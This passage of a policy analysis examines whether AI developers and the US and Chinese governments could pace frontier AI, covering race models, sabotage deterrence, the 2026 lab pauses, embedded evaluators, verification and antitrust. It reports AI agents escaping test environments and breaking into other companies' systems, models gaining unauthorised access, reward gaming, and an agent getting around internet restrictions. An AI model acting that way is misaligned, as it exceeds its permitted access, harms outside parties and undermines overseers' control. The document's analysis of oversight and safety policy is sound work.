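C ≥ W(1 − exp(−B))P/(1 − s) − 1,

where s is the 85% chance that a racing winner keeps control, and B = (1 − s)/σ. It prefers to pause even against a racing frontrunner if

C ≥ sW(exp(B) − 1)P/(1 − s) − 1.

The frontrunner's conditions are the same, with 1 − P in place of P. The table shows the lowest C that meets each condition when W = 1 and σ = 0.1.

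| Lead (Δ) | Frontrunner pauses if the laggard does | Frontrunner pauses regardless | Laggard pauses if the frontrunner does | Laggard pauses regardless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6 | 8.9 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 4.3 | 2.8 | 13.4 |
| 0.2 | Any C | 1.4 | 3.6 | 16.4 |

A moratorium therefore depends mainly on the laggard. At a lead of 0.1 and a C between 0.4 and 2.8, the frontrunner would pause if the laggard did, but the laggard would race anyway. If the United States is ahead, this result supports the American objection that China would not slow down. If C is above 4.3 at the same lead, the frontrunner pauses whatever the laggard does, and the laggard's best response is to pause too. At a lead of 0.2 and a C between 1.4 and 3.6, the frontrunner pauses while the laggard races to overtake it.

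In effect, the case for racing is that C is small. Losing to the rival is 1 unit worse than a safe win, and losing control is 1 + C units worse. With a threshold of 2.8, the laggard will join a pause only if it thinks losing to the rival is at most about 26% as bad as losing control. If both governments thought it was 90% as bad, C would be 0.11, and at a lead of 0.1 both would race.

Pausing becomes easier if winning matters less or luck matters more. Lowering W to 0.7 reduces the laggard's threshold at a lead of 0.1 from 2.8 to about 1.7. If σ doubles to 0.2 instead, the speed gained by racing is less likely to decide the contest, so each side pauses at C = 3 whatever the other does.

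The word "moratorium" is misleading because, in the model, one side still wins the race when both pause, and its AI is perfectly safe. The model therefore compares a fast, dangerous race with a slow, safe one. A true moratorium, in which nobody built superintelligence, might appeal less to the frontrunner and more to the laggard, which would not be agreeing to a race it would probably lose.

Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see losing control of AI as harmful, which would make a moratorium more likely. They cite opinion polls, President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety and the safety institutes that several countries founded. But President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Public alarm also affects C in the model only if it changes what leaders want. Roussel and colleagues don't discuss Chinese leaders' views, although the laggard's view matters most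 in their model.

### Threatening sabotage

A state can also try to stop its rival by force. In 2025, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, proposed a form of deterrence they called mutual assured AI malfunction. Each state would threaten to disable any rival project that seemed close to superintelligence. A state could begin with covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, bomb data centres. If both sides believed the threats, neither would gain by racing.

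The threat has to be worth carrying out. In an invented example, a state would lose 100 units of value if a rival won and 1,000 in a nuclear war. An attack with a 50% chance of stopping the rival would then be worthwhile only if its chance of starting a nuclear war were below 5%. A state that thought the rival's project would kill everyone might accept a far higher risk. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country going to war over apparently harmless research, but they point out that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba.

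*Against racing to AGI* adds several objections. Better security could make sabotage and cyberattacks ineffective, which would leave only missiles. One side might bomb a data centre because it wrongly believed that the other was training a dangerous system there. Deterrence would probably only delay AI, since better algorithms would eventually let developers work without large, visible data centres. States might use the delay to negotiate, unless the threats had made them too hostile. Deterrence works best against a rival that already believes superintelligence is close and that its opponent would fight to prevent it. Leaders who dismissed superintelligence as science fiction might ignore the threat.

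### Two Cold War halts

In November 1969, President Nixon renounced biological weapons and ordered the American stockpile destroyed. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, but the treaty had no inspection system. Soviet leaders secretly expanded their own programme, partly through Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

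The American halt to biological weapons under Nixon is the worst case for anyone who hopes that a rival will follow, because the Soviet program continued. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the Soviet program Biopreparat, later said he had believed that the Americans were still making biological weapons until he visited their old sites in 1991. The halt was real, but it did not convince people whose response mattered. The United States gave up little, however, because Nixon's advisers thought that biological weapons added almost nothing to a nuclear arsenal. A state that gave up superintelligence might not have a similar fallback, especially if superintelligence could disable nuclear weapons.

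The other halt concerned nuclear tests. The Soviet Union announced in March 1958 that it would stop testing, just after finishing a series of tests. The United States and Britain kept testing through the summer, and the Soviet Union started again that autumn. By early November all three countries had stopped, and they held off for nearly three years without a treaty. France, which had made no such promise, tested its first bomb in 1960. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961 and carried out more than 50 tests in just over two months, including the largest nuclear explosion ever.

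Rivals can therefore match each other's restraint for years, at least when violations are easy to see. The moratorium on nuclear tests also shows that a country can use a pause to prepare. The Soviet Union must have planned its 1961 tests while it was still negotiating, which gave it a head start. The United States limited that advantage by testing underground two weeks later, but it did not resume testing in the atmosphere until April 1962. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

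The harm from a broken AI pause would depend on how much a rival could gain before the other side caught up. If AI systems could rapidly build better ones, a head start of a few months might matter much more than it did in 1961.

### Whether China is racing

Rendall and colleagues see little public evidence that China is trying to reach superintelligence before the United States. Neither country has imposed the secrecy that surrounded nuclear weapons. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concluded that the story of a Chinese race for lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies that would benefit from policies that speed up American AI.

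China's public policy also differs from what one would expect of a country secretly seeking dominance. In July 2026, President Xi Jinping promoted open-source AI and offered to help developing countries, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). A state seeking sole control of superintelligence would probably not encourage others to use its best models, although open models can also help a lagging country win users from the leader.

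There is some evidence on the other side. In 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, announced a roadmap towards superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment. But one company's plan does not show that the government shares its goal or timetable. Chinese buyers have ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the most advanced that the United States lets them buy. This might suggest that China is in no great hurry, though Bessent attributes the low orders to China's wish to build its own chip industry.

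On balance, China seems to be competing hard in AI without clearly racing for superintelligence. But the evidence is mostly public, and the Soviet biological weapons programme shows how much a government can hide. Even proof that China was trying to catch up would not show that it would refuse to slow down later, because in Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing, a follower races to catch up whether or not it would slow down afterwards.

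### Talks since September 2026

Trump and Xi agreed in September 2026 to hold regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' statements, which differ mainly in that the White House now calls AI "super intelligence". Both governments promised another exchange by the end of November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that, before the leaders met again that month, Bessent said he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release.

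According to Bessent, the two leaders agreed at their meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), the Chinese state news agency reported only a broader remark by Xi that the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control".

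None of these agreements limits how fast either country develops AI, but they could still reduce some dangers. A reliable incident channel might stop one side from mistaking an accident for an attack, which would matter a great deal if states were threatening to sabotage each other's projects. Sharing test methods could also help both governments agree on how dangerous a model is.

In Shenzhen, Trump also told other leaders that the United States opposed "anything to control or stifle" AI. Three days before the meeting, his Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese companies rent. Chinese officials could cite both as evidence that the United States will not slow down. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

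## Have developers slowed down, and did rivals follow?

OpenAI and Anthropic each paused part of their work in 2026, so we can compare models of AI races with some real behaviour. Most of these pauses affected reinforcement learning (RL), a form of training in which an AI model practises tasks in settings called environments and receives rewards for good results.

### What the companies stopped

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that in July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped from a locked environment and broke into the systems of at least two other companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused RL training for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy, and held back its largest planned RL run for longer. Smaller training runs continued. OpenAI's *Pacing model development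 in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, attributes the slowdown to the attack and to early evidence that the company's next model, Astra, might have dangerous hacking abilities.

According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company restarted the large run on 28 August under new security rules. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI released Astra on 3 September and that the company's president, Greg Brockman, called the model a "generational leap". OpenAI had delayed parts of Astra's development and release, but the large run was for later versions, so any delay from pausing it would mostly affect those.

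OpenAI writes that the new security standards caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Part of this burden continues after the pause, because OpenAI now monitors its most capable models much more closely during training, which takes extra computing power equal to roughly 20% of what the monitored models use to run. This monitoring is closer to pacing than the two-week halt was, because every later run needs more computing power.

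Astra also behaved better than its predecessor in OpenAI's tests. In simulations based on the Hugging Face attack, the earlier model tried to break into surrounding systems 56% of the time, and Astra never did. But OpenAI attributes the improvement to several long-running research efforts, so these results do not show what the pause achieved.

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents during hacking tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, reports that the company then paused outside organisations' hacking tests of unreleased models, and briefly its own. It also paused the riskier reinforcement learning (RL) environments for several weeks. Most RL had resumed by the end of August, but some environments remained on hold.

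Halting the hacking tests did not directly slow frontier AI development, because the tests measure a model's abilities and do not improve them. The RL pause is more relevant, but it was probably smaller than OpenAI's, according to the LessWrong commentary *Anthropic Has Some Alignment Problems*.

Anthropic had also slowed some work earlier in the year. In February it discarded three days of training on one model that had started to game its rewards. In April it froze all changes to its RL environments for about a month, after new ones began arriving faster than it could check them. It found problems in more than 10% of the environments then in use. Separately, to improve security, it paused most new product features and moved about 150 product engineers to security and related work.

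OpenAI's next pause was broader. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got around the company's restrictions on internet access. OpenAI stopped the run and decided never to resume training that model. It then paused "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. The pause was to last until OpenAI had confirmed that the gap was closed and had tested its defences further. OpenAI expects to have to "hit pause" again, according to Condon (2026) in the Associated Press report *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*.

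| Start of pause in 2026 | Developer | What stopped | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic | Changes to its RL environments | About a month |
| After the July attack | OpenAI | RL training of the latest models meant for deployment | Two weeks |
| After the July attack | OpenAI | Its largest planned RL run | Under six weeks |
| After the July disclosures | Anthropic | Riskier RL environments | Several weeks |
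| September | OpenAI | Training, testing and tool use of its most capable models | Until it had closed a security gap and tested further |

### Did one pause cause another?

These pauses refute the claim that no developer can slow down at all and stay competitive. OpenAI stopped some of its most important training for two weeks and still released a major model soon afterwards. The pauses do not show whether a developer could slow down for a year. In Gan's baseline, if one of three labs took two weeks longer over takeoff, the chance of catastrophe would fall only from 75% to about 74.7%.

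OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some RL in the summer, but each was reacting to its own accidents, so the pauses are also weak evidence of how rivals respond. OpenAI's disclosure did prompt the investigation in which Anthropic found its own incidents. That shows the value of openness about accidents, but not that a firm will slow down because its rival has. Better evidence would be a company that had no accident of its own and slowed down after a rival did.

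Rivals also had little time to pause in response. In July, Sam Altman mentioned OpenAI's two-week training pause, but the company did not publish the details until 18 August, after the pause had ended. Anthropic announced its RL pause on 31 August, after most of the work had resumed.

Public statements could be misleading. On 14 August, Anthropic said that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a new 186-page report. OpenAI announced its pause four days later, and Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) described the two companies as diverging, though it noted that neither was stopping. Anthropic had probably already paused some of its RL environments by then.

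The accidents also threatened the companies that caused them, because a developer whose agents break into other companies' systems risks lawsuits, new regulation and the loss of customers. Andrew Freedman of the AI safety nonprofit Fathom told Axios that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without a pause. Even a developer that cared only about its own profits could therefore have had good reason to pause. It would be harder to get such a developer to slow down when most of the danger falls on other people, as in Gan's hazard externality. Anthropic's April freeze also fixed a problem in the company's own products, though it was not a response to a public scandal.

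The September pause could become a better test because it covered more of OpenAI's work and had no fixed end date. But OpenAI tied it to a particular security gap rather than to the general state of safety research.

### Calls for everyone to slow down

Employees of the leading developers published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", on 28 July. It had 1,134 signatories at launch, including Dario Amodei, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). By late September it had more than 1,300. The letter warns that companies may be close to automating AI research. It asks the American government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, according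 to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Their endorsements did not commit them to slowing down.

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and called for slower progress now. His reasons were that AI systems had begun to speed up the development of their successors, and that the Hugging Face attack had shown what a large group of misaligned agents might do. He worried that within six to 12 months a similar group could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

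Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much about these dangers from them. He believes researchers can learn far more from today's models, and that an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk. In Gan's model, too, delay helps only if researchers can use the time well.

His plan has three steps:

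- Each leading developer gives outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's.
- Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed itself only to the first step, which lets outsiders check its conduct but does not limit its speed. Only the second step would slow companies down, and Amodei says parts of it need government support because they raise legal problems. Two weeks after the essay appeared, President Trump said the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes", Condon reports. If Amodei is right that the danger could be less than a year away, there may not be time to wait for support from a government that opposes the plan.

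Anthropic had made a similar distinction in August between pacing within a company, which means choosing safety over speed when they conflict, and pacing across the field, which requires companies and governments to coordinate. It listed its own pauses as examples of the first kind and said the world would benefit from a system for the second "as soon as possible".

Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to match the commitment on evaluators, as The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* reports. He also said companies could start without waiting for legislation or an exemption from competition law. Demis Hassabis called the essay "the right path forward" but thought the details needed work, and he pointed to his own proposal for an industry standards body. Elon Musk wrote only "Dario is right." Satya Nadella of Microsoft backed efforts to make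 the plan "more than just talk", but did not want a handful of companies to control it.

Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan. Their statements are still useful evidence about beliefs. In a stag hunt, public agreement could make each developer more confident that its rivals will slow down too. But agreeing is easy, and even a company that intended to race would have a reason to agree, because it would gain if its rivals slowed down. Slowing down when a rival does would be much stronger evidence than public agreement.

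Altman did announce one possible sacrifice, saying that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because concerns about AI safety made this "ill-advised". The sacrifice may be small, because International Business Times' *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call* notes that his finance chief had already given 2027 as the earliest likely date. The article also notes that Anthropic is a major customer for Musk's data centres, so Musk has a commercial link to the company he was supporting.

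### Would pacing protect the leaders?

Critics suspected that the leading companies wanted to protect their position. The technology investor David Sacks said a company could most easily avoid building superintelligence by agreeing not to build it, and that demanding regulation first would look like blackmail. Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller AI developer Cohere, called the proposed coordination "a cartel by any other name". Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes serious harm more likely. But he notes that Anthropic is currently winning the race and preparing to sell shares, and he doubts the industry should regulate itself.

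Sacks's argument assumes that each company can slow down safely on its own. The pauses partly support him, since OpenAI paused without a law requiring it. But a company that could pause for two weeks might not be able to pause for two years. In a prisoner's dilemma, a developer that sincerely wanted everyone to slow down would still race if it had to act alone. Asking for a rule that binds everyone is therefore consistent with both sincere concern and self-interest.

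The design of a slowdown rule matters more than companies' motives for supporting it. If every developer had to slow down by the same amount, the leader would keep its lead for longer. But the pacing strategy in Fudenberg and Koh's model lets a follower race until it catches up, so the leader gives up its advantage. Companies would be more credible if they supported a rule like that.

A cartel of labs might also reduce the danger, since it would choose the common rule in Gan's model. But it would have no reason to consider customers or the public, so it could choose a speed that was wrong for everybody else. This is a good reason for governments to set the limits, but it does not show that there should be no limits.

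### Races in the laboratory

Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han studied a repeated race between two human players. In each round, both players choose at the same moment between a safe move, which advances them by 1, and an unsafe move, which advances them by 1.5. They also earn points in each round:

| Own move | Points if the rival plays safe | Points if the rival plays unsafe |
|---|---|---|
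| Safe | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2.0 |

The race lasts at least five rounds. It has a 20% chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later one, so it lasts nine rounds on average and nobody knows which round will be the last. The player who is further ahead wins 100 points, and tied players share them.

A winner may then lose everything, including the points from earlier rounds. The probability of this is the share of the winner's moves that were unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. At a maximum of 90%, a winner who played unsafe in a third of the rounds has a 30% chance of losing everything. The loser always keeps its points.

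The next table shows a player's expected points in a nine-round race if each side makes the same move throughout.

| Maximum risk | Both safe | Both unsafe | Unsafe against a safe rival | Safe against an unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 5.4 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 5.4 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 5.4 |

If these were the only two strategies, the game would be deadlock at 10% and a stag hunt at the two higher levels. But players can also take small risks. Even at the 90% level, a single unsafe move against a rival who always plays safe wins the whole prize and is worth about 99 points. If the player makes that move in the first round and the rival copies it in the second, they tie and the move is worth only 54 points, less than the 59 from staying safe. A rival's response can therefore make an unsafe move worse than staying safe, as in Fudenberg and Koh's models.

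Domingos and Han also simulated a population in which successful strategies spread. At 10%, the most common strategy was to always play unsafe. At 60% it was to start unsafe and then copy the rival, and at 90% it was to start safe and then copy the rival.

The human players did not clearly follow this pattern. Domingos and Han had planned in advance to compare the 60% and 90% levels, and they found no clear difference. Their exploratory analyses linked unsafe moves to the rival's previous move, whether the player was ahead or behind, and the player's own first move. If players do respond to the rival's last move, restraint by one side could encourage restraint by the other, but an experiment designed to test this would provide stronger evidence.

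Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, repeated the game with seven language models and extended it to as many as five players. Domingos and Han are among the authors, so this was not an independent replication. Models that made unsafe moves about equally often could respond very differently to their rivals, and adding players had no consistent effect. Group size also changes the payoffs in this game. When all players in a five-player race play safe, each loses 0.2 points a round.

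The models' choices are weak evidence of how companies run by people would behave, and only slightly better evidence of what strategic advice AI systems would give companies. Some models could recall the rules but failed to track the state of the race or calculate expected payoffs. The models' choices could also change when Pham and colleagues presented the same game differently.

Neither experiment closely resembles a race with a risk of extinction, because in both, only a winner can suffer the disaster. A player who is sure to lose gains 1.4 points a round by playing unsafe and faces no danger. This may partly explain why players' choices depended on who was ahead. In a real race, a catastrophe could also kill the people at a company that was behind, whether that company or the leader caused it.

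The rule also changes the value of caution. At the 90% level, a player who stays safe against an always unsafe rival keeps 5.4 points. If the winner's disaster wiped out both players, the safe player would expect only about 0.5 points, making it even less attractive to stay safe alone. But persuading the rival to be careful would be worth much more, because it would make both players safer. A rival's disaster could not hurt the players in these experiments, so they never had the reason to slow down that firms have in Fudenberg and Koh's models.

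## Could a rival's slowdown be verified?

The players in those experiments saw their rival's last move after every round, whereas AI developers mostly see only what their rivals release or announce. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, whether a firm slows down depends on how soon its rival would notice a change of speed, and even a lag of a few months can be too long.

A developer that has stopped usually wants its rivals to know and can tell them the same day, but they need a reason to believe it. If a developer secretly breaks an agreement to pace development, its rivals have to find out for themselves.

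### How long a change of speed stays hidden

Rivals learned of the summer 2026 pauses within weeks, but only because the companies that paused chose to tell them. The rivals had no obvious way to check that the companies had stopped.

Secret progress may take longer to come out, because companies use new models internally before they sell them. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst risks may arise during internal use, "often long before a model is released". Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, gives the example of the July attack on Hugging Face, which came much earlier in development than outside testers usually see a model.

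OpenAI was already describing early evidence of Astra's hacking abilities on 18 August, 16 days before it released the model, and Astra must have existed for some time before that. There is little public evidence on how long companies usually have a model before releasing it, but a few weeks to several months seems a reasonable guess. A company deliberately hiding its progress could wait longer.

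Even a three-month lag could matter a great deal. In Gan's baseline, a lab at full speed makes half of its progress in the last three months of takeoff, and such a lag at that point would hide that entire half.

### What outsiders can see

A pause in capability research is hardest to detect when the developer keeps its chips running. If it switched the chips it had used for that research to serving customers, its data centres could use as much electricity as before.

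| What outsiders can see | What changes if capability research pauses but the chips keep running |
|---|---|
| Chip purchases and data-centre power | Probably nothing |
| Releases | New models stop appearing, but only once the company has released those it had already trained |
| Staff | Researchers may move to safety or product work, and rivals may hear about it informally |
| Publications | Little, if the company already kept its capability findings private |
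| Service to customers | Spare chips may bring lower prices or higher usage limits, but so may more efficient models |

None of these signals would prove that research had paused. Chips and power are more useful for setting an upper limit on how fast a developer could move, since it can't use computing power it doesn't have. Observers could also use them to tell if a company had switched its chips off, though showing restraint this way would be very expensive.

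Companies could publish better evidence themselves. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reports that OpenAI recently released data on its models' perplexity over time. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so a steady fall suggests that models are improving. Rivals could learn something from regular figures like these, but only if an independent party checked that they included the company's best internal models.

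### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI, which both promised outside evaluators employee-like access in September, have begun to let them in on quite different terms.

By 15 October, six people from the evaluation organisation METR had Anthropic computers, office space and access to internal systems, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of Anthropic's models. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can demand redactions in narrow categories, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which government examiners work permanently inside the largest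 banks.

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo says it is sending six people for four months to examine whether training encourages models to subvert their developers' control, and whether anyone would notice. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest RL run, Transluce will look for gaps in the company's own tests, and Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training.

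This is less than Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says only two of the four organisations seem free to talk to employees and none can read the company's internal messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo's team has a list of approved contacts and must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with anyone else. OpenAI says evaluators can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

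These restrictions matter for verifying a slowdown because employees would be among the first to know about a secret project. But a bigger problem is that most of the evaluators study whether models are safe, not how fast the company is developing them. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* does include a method for measuring how much AI automation speeds up capability growth inside a developer. METR has also reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's August risk report. Neither of METR's two assessments at OpenAI seems to cover this subject.

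An evaluator who discovered that a company was speeding up might also be unable to tell the company's rivals. According to Infobae, Anthropic regards information about its computing power and training as commercially sensitive. In early October, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to people quoted in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic says this does not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI says it was not asking to approve whole reports. The companies have also discussed barring evaluators from working inside two labs at the same time. That would protect trade secrets but make it harder to compare two companies' speeds.

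The evaluators' independence is another weak point, because the companies choose them. Anthropic will pay Faculty to evaluate it, although Faculty is part of the consulting firm Accenture, which already runs a business group with Anthropic, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out. A small team can also easily miss things. The researchers who investigated OpenAI after the July attack spent only six days on site, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it, and they reported that the agents had much worse judgement than human researchers.

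Embedded evaluators could still cut the lag to weeks if their contracts let them see how a company divides its computing power and promptly say whether it has kept to its declared pace. A short monthly statement would reveal far fewer secrets than a full report. But every leading developer would have to take part, since evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI learn little about what a third company is doing.

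### Reports to governments

A government could require the same information by law. President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety made companies share safety test results with the American government, as CGTN (2026) reports. In 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring regular reports on advanced models and large computing clusters, but it had not taken effect when Trump revoked Biden's order.

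Some narrower duties remain. A California law in force since January 2026 requires large developers to send state officials summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. They must do this every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. In the European Union, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a general-purpose model will exceed 10²⁵ training operations.

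A rival would not quickly learn from either duty that a company had stopped. California keeps the summaries confidential, and they concern risk more than speed. The European rule applies to companies that put models on the European market, so it might not cover a model that never leaves the company. It also reveals little about progress after a model has passed the threshold. A regulator could use such reports to enforce a common rule, but a company deciding whether to slow down voluntarily would still have to trust its rivals.

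### Checking chips across borders

Neither the United States nor China could rely on the other's regulator, so each would want to inspect the other's computing power. They could declare their large data centres and count the chips in them. Satellite images and electricity records would help to find undeclared ones. Inspectors would then have to establish what the chips were doing. Under one proposal, chips would record samples of their work, and developers would hand over records of each training run. Inspectors could repeat randomly chosen parts of the run and check that the results matched.

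How much inspectors would have to check depends on how small a violation matters. Suppose three labs follow the common rule in Gan's baseline, which limits capability research to 0.06% of computing power. If one uses 1% and nobody notices, it finishes in about 46 months, while the others take 69, and its chance of winning the prize rises from 33% to 74%. Such a small share has a large effect because returns to computing power diminish steeply in the model, so a lab needs four times as much to do research twice as fast.

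Inspectors examining randomly chosen hours of chip use would need about 320 checks for a 95% chance of catching this lab, even if they always recognised forbidden research. If the lab went back to spending 50% of its chip use on forbidden research, five checks would be enough for the same chance. Random inspection is much better at detecting a full-scale race than a small secret programme.

Recognising forbidden research would be difficult too. During reinforcement learning, a model spends much of its time producing answers, which can look like ordinary use by customers. A lab could also run many small experiments instead of one large one, or discover better algorithms that need fewer chips. Random checks of declared data centres would miss undeclared ones. An inspector who could see everything would also be well placed to steal secrets, a particular worry for whichever country is ahead.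 The new incident channel between the United States and China would not solve any of these problems.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes its four layers. Each company should monitor its models' abilities and alignment, and make sure the models do not break into other systems. An internal team checks that these controls work, and an independent outside auditor checks them again. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

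The accord is voluntary and sets no penalties. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord does not appoint a common auditor or specify how auditors should test models.

Gan argues that the accord will not slow the race, because it leaves each company free to choose its own speed. In his model, a lab gains just as much from finishing sooner with an audit as without one. Audits could still lower the risk by making labs do more safety research, but the labs would respond by speeding up, so the risk would fall much less than under a common rule on speed. If audits raised safety research to 25% of each lab's computing power, capability research would rise from 50% to 75%, with the extra computing power taken from serving customers. Turning the four layers into law would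 not change this unless the law also limited speed.

His model leaves out one way an audit could slow a company down. An auditor could find a serious problem, and the board committee could halt training until the company fixed it. OpenAI's pauses show that a security failure can cause this kind of delay. But a board worried about falling behind could decide that a quick repair was enough. The accord also does not require companies to publish audit results, so rivals might never learn that a company had stopped, and would then have no reason to stop too.

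### If every lab published its findings

Gan finds that three labs would slow to the pace of the common rule, even without a speed limit, if each immediately published all its capability findings. They would then all work from the same frontier, which would remove both forces behind the race.

There is no contest because no lab can get ahead. One lab's discovery brings every lab's arrival forward by the same amount, so that lab's chance of winning the prize stays at one in three.

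The hazard externality disappears when labs publish their findings, because a lab no longer keeps the whole gain in speed from its own research. If one of the three labs does a little more research and keeps the findings private, it alone arrives sooner, while the added danger threatens all three. If it publishes them, all three arrive sooner, but each by only a third as much, because the shared frontier depends on their average effort. The extra danger to the lab is the same in both cases, so when it publishes, its gain from speed is a third as large relative to that danger. This exactly cancels the effect of ignoring its two rivals' losses.

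Gan gives three reasons why real open releases fall short of this. First, companies release findings late, which gives them a head start. In his baseline, a six-month head start over two level rivals raises a lab's chance of winning from 33% to 44%. Second, companies keep some research private and can use it to race. Third, published findings reach foreign rivals, which his model leaves out.

The most serious problem may be that full publication would give a careless developer everything that careful ones had discovered. The model also leaves out the harm that people could do by misusing those discoveries. Nor would publication solve the verification problem, because a lab that published nothing for three months might have paused or might be hiding its results, and its rivals would still need an inspector to find out which.

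### Would an agreement to slow down be legal?

Each company can lawfully decide on its own to slow down. An agreement between rivals to do so is legally riskier, because American competition law bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn price-fixing without considering its possible benefits, but they judge many other agreements by a "rule of reason", weighing how much an agreement harms competition against how much it helps competition.

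Safety is a weak defence under that rule. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a professional society that had banned engineers from competing on price because, the society argued, price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The court held that a defendant cannot justify an agreement by arguing that competition itself is unreasonable. Supporters of pacing make an argument about AI similar to the society's.

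An agreement to slow research can also break competition law, even if it doesn't fix prices. In 1969 the American government sued the leading carmakers for agreeing to hold back pollution controls, and they settled. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust more thoroughly than the law required. Those companies held back technology that would have protected the public, whereas AI developers would be holding back technology that might endanger it. That difference might persuade a court or a regulator, but a company could not count on it.

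Gan cites Justice Department guidance that applies the more lenient rule of reason to qualifying joint ventures and work on technical standards. This probably helps companies that want to do safety research together or agree on common tests. It is less likely to cover a simple promise to slow down, since the law behind the guidance generally excludes agreements that restrict members' research outside the venture. Gan thinks there is a case for treating safety and pacing standards differently from agreements on prices or output, but he does not claim that an exemption would be harmless. A law firm he cites says even the White House accord may raise antitrust concerns, because its signatories are to meet regularly to set standards.

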